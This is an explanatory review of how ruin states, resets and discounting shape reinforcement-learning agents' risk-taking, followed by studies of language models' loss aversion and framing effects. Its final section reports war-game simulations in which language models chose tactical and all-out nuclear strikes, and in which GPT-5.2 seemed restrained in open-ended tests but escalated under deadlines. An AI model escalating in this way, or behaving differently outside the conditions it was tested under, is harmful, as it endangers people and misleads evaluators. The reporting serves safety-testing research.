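Bankruptcy or a fatal crash ends the task, unlike a supervisor's stop, which only interrupts it, so bootstrapping past such an ending would be a mistake. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, shows that the possibility of such an ending can make a risk-neutral agent cautious in some situations and reckless in others.

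The agent has a stock S and is ruined for good if it falls to zero or below. At each step it can take a safe action that changes the stock by a fixed amount a, or a gamble that adds w with probability p and otherwise subtracts l. Its reward is the change in the stock. The value of acting as well as possible satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state equal to that of its best action:

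V(S) = max{ a + γV(S + a), p[w + γV(S + w)] + (1 − p)[−l + γV(S − l)] }.

The first expression is for the safe action and the second for the gamble. Once the agent is ruined, V is fixed at a penalty K.

In the growth case, the safe action adds 1, while the gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. With γ at 0.95 and K at −100, the agent gambles when it is far from ruin but plays safe in the 30 closest states, where one loss would ruin it. It would then take the penalty and lose all its later winnings, which an agent far from ruin expects to be worth about 5.1/0.05 = 102. So it plays safe, giving up about 4 a step on average, until it can lose once without being ruined.

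In the decline case, the safe action subtracts 16, while the gamble adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, an average loss of 18. With γ still at 0.95 and K at −100,000, the agent plays safe when it is far from ruin but gambles in the 16 states closest to it. In those states, the safe action leads to certain ruin at the next step, while the gamble has a 40% chance of avoiding it. Gambling can only delay ruin, since both actions lose on average, but the delay is worthwhile because discounting makes a later penalty count for less.

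Chen solved the equation for 495 combinations of settings. In all 69 decline cases, the agent gambled in the states nearest ruin. An agent that learned by trial and error, without being given the odds, reproduced both patterns. Its value estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in the growth case and 1.00 in the decline case. But the model has one stock, two actions and one kind of ruin, and nobody has tested the prediction in a large neural network.

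The results resemble the human tendency to be cautious about gains and gamble to avoid losses, though Chen doesn't claim that they explain it. The results do mean that an observer can't infer loss aversion from an agent's choices alone, since a risk-neutral agent near a boundary may make the same choices.

### Why the loss-sensitivity ratio can mislead

Chen also measures how much more value the agent loses from a lost gamble than it gains from a won one:

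λ*(S) = [V(S) − V(S − l)] / [V(S + w) − V(S)].

Far from ruin, this ratio settles at a constant. When wins and losses are the same size, the constant is easy to work out. Write u for the gap between the agent's value and the value it would have if ruin were impossible. Where the agent always gambles, the gap satisfies

u(S) = γ[p × u(S + w) + (1 − p) × u(S − w)].

Suppose each win multiplies the gap by some z below 1, so that each loss divides it by z. Substituting this in gives

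γ[pz + (1 − p)/z] = 1.

A loss lowers the agent's value by u/z − u, and a win raises it by u − uz. The first divided by the second is 1/z. Multiplying the equation for z through by z makes it a quadratic, whose smaller solution is

z = [1 − √(1 − 4γ²p(1 − p))] / (2γp).

When p is 0.65 and γ is 0.95, z is about 0.467 and the ratio is about 2.1. Lowering γ to 0.8 reduces z to about 0.340 and raises the ratio to about 2.9. The ratio of 2.1 is close to Kahneman and Tversky's estimate of 2.25 for human loss aversion, although this agent values gains and losses equally. The size of the stakes and the penalty for ruin don't affect the ratio.

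Chen's ratio compares slopes of the value function and doesn't measure choices, so its resemblance to the loss-aversion coefficient λ can mislead. Under the simple rule for loss aversion, a person with a λ of 2.1 would refuse an even-stakes bet with a 65% chance of winning, because 2.1 × 0.35 is more than 0.65. Chen's agent has a ratio of 2.1 when it is far from ruin, yet it always accepts the bet there. The ratio leaves out the immediate reward, which determines the agent's choice when ruin is far away.

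Lowering the discount factor makes the mismatch worse. In the growth case with γ = 0.95, the agent is cautious near ruin because it values the rewards that ruin would take away. At γ = 0.1, it gives those rewards so little weight that it gambles in every state, even one step from ruin. Yet the ratio rises from about 2.2 to about 29, which might suggest extreme caution. At γ = 0, the agent ignores future rewards and compares only an average gain of 5.1 with a sure gain of 1.

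### Resets that have a price

A designer doesn't have to stop counting rewards after every failure. If someone can pick up a fallen robot and put it back at the start, the rewards it earns afterwards may matter as much as those before the fall. The designer can then treat the whole sequence as a continuing task and penalize the agent for each reset.

This changes what the agent maximises. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that when episodes repeat one after another,

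expected total per episode = average reward per step × expected episode length.

An agent has a reason to make episodes longer if it is judged on its total reward per episode, but not if it is judged on its long-run average. Suppose a careful robot earns 6 a step and falls after 1,000 steps, while a fast one earns 8 a step and falls after 100. The careful robot earns 6,000 per episode and the fast one 800. But if resets are instant and carry no penalty, the fast robot earns more over any long period. If each fall carries a penalty, the fast robot still earns more as long as the penalty is below about 222.

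Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, compared the two objectives on five simulated robots with four learning algorithms. In the continuing version, each fall cost 10 and the robot started again. In the episodic version, the agent learned to maximise its rewards only up to the fall. The researchers then ran both sets of trained agents in the continuing version for 10,000 steps. The gap in the number of falls was largest for Humanoid, a two-legged robot:

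| Algorithm | Reward per step, continuing training | Reward per step, episodic training | Falls, continuing training | Falls, episodic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| TD3 | 7.92 | 5.67 | 111.6 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 7.65 | 5.30 | 171.5 | 66.0 |
| DDPG | 6.12 | 5.68 | 330.9 | 43.6 |

Continuing training gave a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm and more falls in 13, though some of the differences were small. On Humanoid, the extra falls were worthwhile under the stated penalties. With SAC, they added about 0.16 a step in penalties, while the average reward rose by 1.85.

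Ending an episode when a robot falls acts like a much larger penalty than an explicit one of 10. With γ at 0.99, a robot that earns 6 a step expects a discounted total of about 6/0.01 = 600 from staying upright. If it falls, it loses all of this in episodic training, but in continuing training it loses 10 plus whatever reward it misses while getting back up to speed. An agent trained in episodes may therefore look timid because ending the episode penalizes falls by an amount nobody chose.

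Wan and colleagues also tested different explicit penalties for falling. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut SAC's falls on Humanoid from 215 to 2, with almost no change in reward before the penalty was subtracted. For TD3 on the same robot, falls dropped from 275 to 6 and reward rose from 6.2 to 7.8, apparently because the higher penalty helped TD3 find a better way of walking. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, the higher penalty reduced the reward for three of the four algorithms.

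Adding a penalty for each reset also removes the wolf's reason to crash. If the next chase starts immediately and its penalties count too, hitting the boulder loses a point without ending the time penalties. Adding the same constant to every reward should make no difference in a continuing task, because no policy can change the number of steps. But adding 100 to every reward badly hurt nearly all the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested. The constant made every state's value enormous, which hid the small differences between states that the algorithms needed to learn. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward fixed this.

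A designer can also make a violation reduce the weight of the agent's later rewards instead of cutting them off entirely. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a violation of size c multiplies the weight of all later rewards by e^(−kc), where k sets how strict the rule is. If kc is 0.1, the agent keeps about 90% of its later value, and if kc is 3, about 5%. The simulation continues after a violation, and the learner still bootstraps at time limits. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one grows with the rewards the agent can still expect, so it shares some of the effects of ending the episode, including the dependence on whether later rewards are positive.

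Removing resets makes learning harder. Wan and colleagues trained agents on five tasks without resets, then added random resets with a probability of at most 1% per step. Performance improved in most cases, and on a task where a humanoid robot had to learn to stand up, SAC's gain over a random policy roughly tripled. Without resets, some agents got stuck in poor positions, while others drifted into increasingly unusual ones. Because the resets were random and the rewards after them still counted, agents could benefit from a fresh start without treating it as the end.

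## How does discounting decide which long-run gains are worth a loss now?

Even when no episode boundary cuts off an agent's later rewards, a discount factor below 1 shrinks them. Take again the agent that can pay 10 now to gain 1 at every later step for ever. With a discount factor of γ, the gains are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). The value of paying is therefore

−10 + γ/(1 − γ).

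With γ at 0.95 this is +9, as before, but with γ at 0.9 it is −1. The sign changes at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with γ just below this threshold turns down a gain whose undiscounted total is unlimited, because most of it arrives so late that discounting reduces it to almost nothing.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of the weights on all steps, including a weight of 1 for the present step. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent will accept a loss now of at most one less than this number in return for a gain of 1 on every later step. An agent that doesn't discount would make the same choices if its run had a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, and the effective horizon would then be the run's average length.

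Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but rewards more than 100 steps away carry about 37% of the total weight, and those more than 300 steps away carry about 5%. If an episode ended after 100 steps, no later reward would count.

A discount factor applies per step, so the same factor discounts the future faster in real time when steps are shorter. With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is 100 seconds for an agent that acts every second and 100 days for one that acts once a day. Suppose the investment costs 10 and earns 1 a day. An agent that acts daily with γ at 0.95 values it at +9. If a designer lets the agent act every hour but leaves γ at 0.95, each step earns only 1/24, and the investment is worth 19/24 − 10, or about −9.2. To keep the agent equally patient, the designer would have to increase γ to about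 0.998, the 24th root of 0.95.

### Impatience is not risk aversion

The gains from this investment are certain, so an agent that refuses it is impatient rather than risk-averse. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives another example with no randomness. One route gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, an agent with γ below about 0.84 keeps choosing the smaller reward and earns half as much as it could.

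The same agent may be willing to gamble. Samuelson's coin toss, which wins $200 or loses $100, has an expected value of $50 for any γ if it pays out immediately. If the win and the loss arrive after the same delay, discounting shrinks both by the same factor, so the toss is still worth taking.

Discounting can also make an agent take more risk, because it shrinks delayed losses as well as delayed gains. Suppose an action earns 1 now but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 fifty steps later. The expected loss is 10, so the action loses 9 on average. An agent with γ at 0.99 counts the expected loss as about 6 and refuses. With γ at 0.95, it counts the loss as about 0.8 and takes the action. An agent with γ at 0.9 would take this action and also refuse the investment, so the same discount factor can look reckless in one choice and cautious in the other.

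A discounting agent prefers a gain with uncertain timing to one of the same size and average delay that arrives at a known time. With γ at 0.95, a gain of 100 that will certainly arrive in ten steps is worth about 60. If it is equally likely to arrive now or in twenty steps, it is worth about 68. For losses, the same arithmetic makes the agent prefer a known time.

### Why designers still choose short horizons

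Designers who care about the long run often choose a low discount factor anyway, partly because it reduces noise. If the rewards at each step are independent and have a variance of 1, the discounted return has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²). This is about 5 when γ is 0.9 and about 50 when γ is 0.99, so a learner needs roughly ten times as many runs at 0.99 to estimate the return with the same precision.

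A short horizon can also limit the damage from errors in an agent's model of the world, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent uses data to estimate how each action changes the state, then plans as if the estimates were correct. The designer judges the resulting policy with a fixed discount factor, γ_eval, but can make the agent plan with a lower one, γ.

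Lowering γ reduces the number of policies the agent might choose. At γ = 0, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, so errors about what happens next can't affect its choice. As γ rises, different estimates of what happens next can lead it to more policies. If the agent knows the rewards and has ten states and two actions, the number of policies that could look optimal grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

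Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. Jiang and colleagues prove this by imagining a slower version of the world. If a policy is best for an agent with γ at 0.9, it is also best for one with γ at 0.95 when the state stays the same about 53% of the time, because the slower pace exactly offsets the agent's extra patience.

With little data, a large choice of policies leads to overfitting, which means that the agent picks a policy suited to accidents in its sample. The loss from planning with γ instead of using the best policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

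R(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n)).

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could look optimal, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. The first term, the loss from being short-sighted, equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second term, the loss from errors in the model, grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The γ that minimises the bound therefore tends to rise as the agent gathers more data.

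The bound is too loose to help a designer choose γ. With ten states, two actions, 20 observations of each, γ_eval at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, it exceeds 170R at 95% confidence, although no policy could lose more than 100R.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments give better evidence. They generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, to 0.99. For each environment, they drew 1,000 datasets of each size, with 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs. They found a similar pattern with UCT, a method that plans by simulating possible futures. In a task whose episodes last hundreds of steps, looking fewer than 20 steps ahead worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

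Random environments probably favour short horizons, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and the effects of a single choice soon fade. With a discount factor γ of 0.65, an agent won't accept an immediate loss of more than about 1.9 for a gain of 1 on every later step, however good its model is.

How much an agent loses by using a short horizon depends on whether its actions affect later states. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) derives a bound that accounts for this. If a shop's recommendation today doesn't change which customers arrive tomorrow, the shop loses nothing by setting the discount factor γ to 0. The paper's results also suggest that short horizons can help agents that see only part of the state, as most agents outside simulations do.

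### Maximising the average reward instead

Designers can avoid discounting by having the agent maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited run. Such an agent makes the investment, because doing so raises its long-run average from 0 to 1. It would also accept a loss of 10 million for the same gain, since a single loss doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps.

Long-run average reward can't distinguish good one-off projects from bad ones. If an agent gives up 10 units of reward to gain 1 per step for only nineteen steps, its long-run average is 0, the same as if it had declined the project. The average is also 0 if the agent gives up 30 units. Average reward is therefore a better guide when opportunities keep recurring.

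Naik and colleagues argue that average reward is the right goal for continuing tasks with function approximation, in which a compact formula such as a neural network replaces a table with an entry for every state. A table can represent a policy that is best in every state. A network can't represent every policy, and of two that it can represent, one may do better in some states and worse in others. To rank them, the designer needs a single score, and so has to choose how much weight to give each state.

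One natural choice is to weight states by how often the policy visits them. If the agent starts in a state drawn with these weights, its expected reward at every step is the long-run average, r̄. Its discounted value is then

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ).

For any given discount factor γ, averaging the discounted values of the states a policy visits over the long run ranks policies in the same order as average reward does, so discounting makes no difference to the goal. The designer could instead use only the value of the starting state, but this gives too much weight to the beginning of a run that may never return to that state.

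Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state instead of maximising this score. Their behaviour therefore depends on γ, as in the choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2.

In any environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent that discounts with a high enough γ also maximises average reward. Its optimal policy stops changing once γ is above a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor, which is 10/11 for the endless investment. The policy above this threshold handles one-off projects better than the average-reward criterion does. With γ close enough to 1, the agent accepts the nineteen-step project with an initial loss of 10 and refuses the one with an initial loss of 30.

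Naik and colleagues argue that the designer usually doesn't know the threshold, because it depends on how long actions take to have their effects, and that many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that raising γ works best when the best action is much better than the alternatives. Over long horizons, the differences between actions can become too small for a network to learn.

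### Reward centring

Much of the instability comes from a large constant in every state's value, the same problem that arose when Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, in which the agent earns 3 on leaving the first state and nothing on leaving the others, an average of 1 per step. With γ at 0.99, the three states are worth about 101, 99 and 100. Only the differences between these values matter for choosing actions, and an error of 2% in one estimate could hide them.

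The constant is r̄/(1 − γ), which is 100 here and would be 1,000 if γ were 0.999. Reward centring removes it by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. The three values then become about 1, −1 and 0, and they hardly change as γ rises.

Naik and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a limited number of servers. When γ was 0.999, a standard learner's estimated values were around 1,434, compared with 0.5 for a learner with centred rewards. Only the standard learner did worse when γ was close to 1.

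When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on larger tasks without centring, performance usually fell. On Humanoid with resets after falls, all four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over a random policy. But on a swimming robot without resets, two algorithms' advantage grew about eightfold. With centring, a higher γ still reduced long-run performance on these tasks, though much less sharply, so designers still have to tune γ.

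### Discount factors in language-model training

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reinforcement learning usually treats each token as an action. Often the only reward comes at the end of the response, such as 1 for a correct answer. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. They can do this because every response ends, which keeps the return finite.

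Discounting each token would heavily penalise long answers. Even with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the reward for a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would be worth only about 0.00004 of its full value at the first token. With γ at 1, a long correct answer is worth as much as a short one.

Agents that work in turns, for example by using a tool and reading the result before acting again, are also often trained without discounting. *EPO* (2025) describes training on simulated household and science tasks with γ = 1 and a single reward for success. Some methods discount each turn. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) uses discounting to account for the order of turns when it assigns credit.

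Discounting can hurt performance when a task needs many turns. In *ProCredit* (2026), raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1 improved scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. At 0.95, the first turn is credited with 63% of the final reward in a successful ten-turn run, but only about 14% in a forty-turn run. *ProCredit* calls this a "length tax". Most of the lost performance was on medium and hard tasks, where discounting discouraged steps the agent needed.

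Discounting is useful when extra turns are wasteful. In an experiment in *GEM* (2025), a small model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Lower discount factors pushed it towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. But discounting doesn't combine well with GRPO, a popular method that compares several attempts at a task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit.

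*Kevin* (2025) is the closest parallel to accepting a loss now for later gains. It trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips and improve them over several turns. Scoring each turn by its own program failed to reward weak early attempts that led to much better ones. Giving every turn the best score of the run ignored what each turn had contributed. Over eight turns, the most effective method credited each turn with its own score plus later scores, using a discount factor of 0.4 per turn. The resulting model did worse on the first turn but improved most over the run.

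A discount factor of 0.4 still gives very little weight to later turns. In an endless run, it would justify losing 1 now only if each later turn gained more than 1.5. This factor presumably worked because improvements in this task tend to appear within a turn or two. These experiments measured how well models performed, not how willing they were to take risks.

### When early tokens get too little credit

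Setting γ to 1 doesn't ensure that early tokens get proper credit for the final result. PPO relies on a value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. After each token, the learner calculates an error, δ, equal to any reward received plus the change in the prediction. It then estimates the token's advantage, meaning how much better the token was than the model's average choice, as

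δ_t + wδ_{t+1} + w²δ_{t+2} + … .

The fading factor w lies between 0 and 1. Most papers write it as λ, but it has nothing to do with loss aversion. When w is 1, the predictions in between cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the prediction before the token. When w is 0.95, the error at the end is weighted by about 0.006 for a token 100 places earlier.

Unlike a lower discount factor, a lower fading factor doesn't change the goal. If the value model were perfect, a good early token would raise its prediction immediately and get the right credit on average. Fading does harm when the predictions are wrong, because the credit for early tokens depends almost entirely on them.

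Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With ordinary PPO and w at 0.95, its answers became much shorter and it solved only 5.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The shorter answers came from a separate fault. The researchers had built the value model from a reward model trained to score only finished answers, so it gave low scores to unfinished ones. This gave early tokens too much credit and favoured short answers. Training the value model properly beforehand stopped the collapse.

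Fading also distorted the value model's training, because the final reward barely affected its targets for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore set w to 1 for the value model and kept it below 1 for the policy. The model solved 41.9% of the problems with both changes, compared with 29.4% without the separate fading factors.

That comparison may not isolate the effect of fading. The paper reports the same AIME scores for a run in which nothing fades, because w is 1 for both the value model and the policy. If the two runs had the same settings, the lower score reflects noisy policy updates rather than lost credit. With w at 1 for the value model, the policy did best when its own w was 0.95 or 0.99, so some fading helped there.

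*VAPO* (2025), which describes a later system from the same company, gives clearer support. Yue, Yuan and colleagues report an AIME score of 60 with separate fading factors and 33 without them, and they attribute the lower score to the final reward fading away. They also raise the policy's factor for longer answers, from 0.98 at 1,000 tokens to 0.998 at 10,000. Without this adjustment, the score was 45. Even with the adjustment, the error at the end of the answer reaches the first token with a weight of only about two billionths, so early tokens still depend on a good value model.

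Removing fading completely doesn't make the value model accurate. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) set both γ and w to 1, then checked whether the value model correctly identified if a stretch of reasoning had made success more or less likely. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first check and 45.9% at the last, no better than guessing. In one answer, a false claim reduced the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the value model predicted a slight increase.

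Wang and colleagues redesigned the value model so that it makes each prediction by adding up changes from token to token. In a controlled test, this raised its accuracy only from about 51% to 53%, but the average mathematics scores of two models rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points. Small improvements in assigning credit may therefore matter a lot over long answers.

Designers can also make each step longer for agents that work in turns. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats a whole turn as one action and estimates its advantage with a turn-level value model. If a run has twenty turns of 500 tokens each and w is 0.95, the final error reaches the first turn with a weight of about 0.38, compared with practically zero if every token counts as a step.

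## Do language models take different risks under frequent reports or deadlines?

Short accounting periods might change a language model's choices even if nobody trains it on them. A prompt can include a schedule of hourly reports or a Friday deadline, and each report adds text that can affect the model's next choice. Few researchers have tested how such reports and deadlines affect risk-taking, and the most direct test is in a student thesis from Utrecht University.

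Wang (2025), in *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, repeated Gneezy and Potters' lottery experiment with people and with agents built on DeepSeek's language models. Both groups took less risk when feedback was frequent. This pattern did not hold when people could consult DeepSeek as a financial adviser. People who accepted its advice tended to stick with their existing choices, while those who rejected it took more risk under frequent feedback.

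This appears to be the only replication of the lottery experiment with language models, and one thesis on one family of models is weak evidence about the others. The original design also can't separate the effect of frequent reports from that of frequent decisions. The 1997 experiment is famous, so DeepSeek's training data probably include its findings, and the agents may have reproduced them rather than shown their own attitude to risk.

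### One bet or five

A larger experiment used bets like the one Samuelson offered over lunch. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, offered nine bets to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models. Each bet was worth 750 yuan on average. In some conversations the model could take the bet once, and in others five times. The models accepted 80% of the single bets and 90% of the series of five.

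One of the nine bets gave an even chance of winning 2,000 yuan or losing 500. Zhou and colleagues also offered this bet to two newer models and compared the results with a 1992 experiment in which Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky offered people the same bet in dollars.

| | Accepts one bet | Accepts five bets |
|---|---|---|
| People (1992) | 43% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
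| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% | 84% |

Loss aversion probably doesn't explain why Llama 4 Scout refused the single bet more than half the time. The possible gain is four times the possible loss, so under the simple rule an agent refuses the bet only if its λ is above 4. Researchers who have measured λ in other language models have found much lower values.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models were predicting what a person would say, because the prompt told them to decide like a person. Zhou and colleagues chose this wording after simpler prompts led some models to refuse or give one-sided answers.

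The experiment varied the number of bets as well as the accounting period, so an agent could prefer five bets simply because their average total gain is larger.

### Are language models loss-averse enough?

Myopic loss aversion requires a loss-averse agent. In the original lottery, the simple rule predicts a switch only if λ is between 1.25 and 1.56.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) estimated λ for nine models from their choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the usual human figure of 2.25. When they varied how they presented the choices to two of the models, λ ranged from 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 nano and from 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5. Only the top of Kimi's range reaches the values at which the lottery could reveal an effect.

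Five of the nine models, including these two, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount. The lottery also has a positive average payoff, so models like these should usually accept it no matter how often they see results.

But a model's loss aversion (λ) isn't fixed. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, coin tosses with a win of $6 or a loss of between $2 and $10. Some prompts included a paper about loss aversion in people, or just its abstract.

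| Human λ reported in the paper | GPT-4o's λ after the abstract | GPT-4o's λ after the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

Without a paper, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, about what a risk-neutral agent would score on this test. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated λ by dividing the $6 gain by the largest loss the model accepted and by the smallest it refused, then averaging the two ratios. An agent that accepts a possible loss of $5 but refuses one of $6, which would make the toss's average payoff zero, scores (6/5 + 6/6)/2 = 1.1.

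The abstract reporting strong loss aversion raised GPT-4o's average λ above the range in which the lottery can reveal an effect, while the full paper moved it into that range. A single document in the prompt could therefore determine whether a test of reporting frequency finds an effect. The abstracts had much less influence on Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5, whose λ was 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

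These prompts told the models to use only the information provided, so the models may partly have been following instructions. But the effect also appeared without that instruction, when the researchers described an invented experiment. Qwen's λ was 1.74 when the participants were described as loss-averse and about 0.94 when they were described as favouring gains. Changing the number of participants from 10,583 to 43 made almost no difference.

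This makes it more plausible that Wang's agents were imitating the people in the 1997 experiment. But Yechiam and Tarabeih tested only the effect of text in the prompt, and findings that a model learned in training may affect it differently.

### Judging results separately or together

Showing a model several results at once changes how it rates them. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how good or bad different gains and losses would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, its size made little difference to the rating, and even small amounts often got ratings near the ends of the scale. Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion.

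When all the amounts appeared in one list, the ratings from GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rose almost in proportion to the money. The bias towards gains disappeared for GPT-5 nano and became a slight bias towards losses for Kimi. When the models rated one amount at a time with their earlier ratings visible, the results fell in between.

The separate ratings didn't reliably explain the models' choices any better than the amounts of money did, so asking an agent how it feels about a loss is a poor way to predict what risks it will take. A model that did choose according to the ratings would care mainly about how often it won. It would then be very sensitive to the accounting period, because three rounds of the original lottery together end in a loss much less often than a single round.

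Yechiam and Tarabeih found a related effect in choices. When GPT-4o answered for all the coin tosses at once, the human behaviour described in the prompt affected its answer only for the toss with equal gains and losses, where copying people doesn't reduce the average result. In both experiments, the models received the amounts side by side rather than as a total. Still, the results suggest that presenting choices or outcomes together can make models behave more like a risk-neutral agent.

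### Reasoning models and conversational models

Some models are much less sensitive than others to how a choice is presented. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the prompt described the outcomes as gains or losses.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were hardly affected. The leading ones' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral agent. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, which answer more directly. Describing outcomes as losses changed the conversational models' choices a lot, and more than it changed people's.

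Mathematical training seems to explain much of this difference. Ge and colleagues compared open models with versions of the same models trained for mathematical reasoning, and the trained versions were much closer to risk neutral. DeepSeek makes models of both kinds, so a result for one of its models may not hold for another.

The experiment also used prompts that resembled reports, listing 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds. With these prompts, every leading model behaved less like a risk-neutral agent, but the change was usually moderate for reasoning models and very large for conversational ones. An agent that has to work out the odds from its reports may therefore take different risks from one that knows them, even if neither is loss-averse.

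Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that language models' answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced. Payne (2025) concluded in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* that prospect theory emerges in language models.

These findings may be compatible with those of Ge and colleagues, who found that larger open models generally resembled both people and a risk-neutral agent more closely than smaller ones did. Greater size may make a model's preferences more human, and mathematical training may make them more risk-neutral. Bini and colleagues also reduced the biases by prompting models to make rational decisions, so a designer may be able to avoid some of these biases without further training.

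### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

An agent that gets reports sees its results so far, while an agent with a deadline knows when results will stop counting. The best evidence on deadlines comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a set of war games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option an escalation score, with 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

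Payne ran 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline. In three of the 21, a model played against a copy of itself. The others went as follows:

| Players | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 v. Gemini 3 Flash | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 v. GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash v. GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games but six of its eight games with deadlines. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of open-ended games. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war because random accidents in the simulation raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

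Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines. Its median peak escalation was about 850 in both cases, so these results don't show that deadlines changed how much risk it took. It lost more often mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

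The sample is very small. If deadlines made no difference, a change as large as GPT-5.2's would still happen about 6% of the time by chance, and the same is true of Claude's. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents in the two kinds of game. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player overall, while five of its eight games with deadlines were against Gemini, the weakest.

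The scenarios also differed in subject, with some concerning the credibility of an alliance and others a regime's survival or the fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that building the deadlines into particular scenarios makes it impossible to fully separate their effects from those of the scenarios, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines mattered. However, a threat to a regime's survival is a reason to escalate even without a deadline. In one such game, GPT-5.2 warned in its notes that "the existential framing and time pressure" might bias its assessments. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would show how much the scenario and the deadline each contribute.

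Even if the deadlines caused the change, GPT-5.2 didn't necessarily come to prefer risk. A side that is losing on the last turn has little to gain by waiting, just as the car in the queue should overtake when it has one step left. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit, which fits this explanation, but the other half ended in early knockouts, which last-minute gambles can't explain.

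Payne concludes that safety tests should vary time limits as well as scenarios, because a model that seems restrained in open-ended tests may become aggressive under a deadline. GPT-5.2's opponents wrongly expected its restraint to last. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before losing to a nuclear attack.

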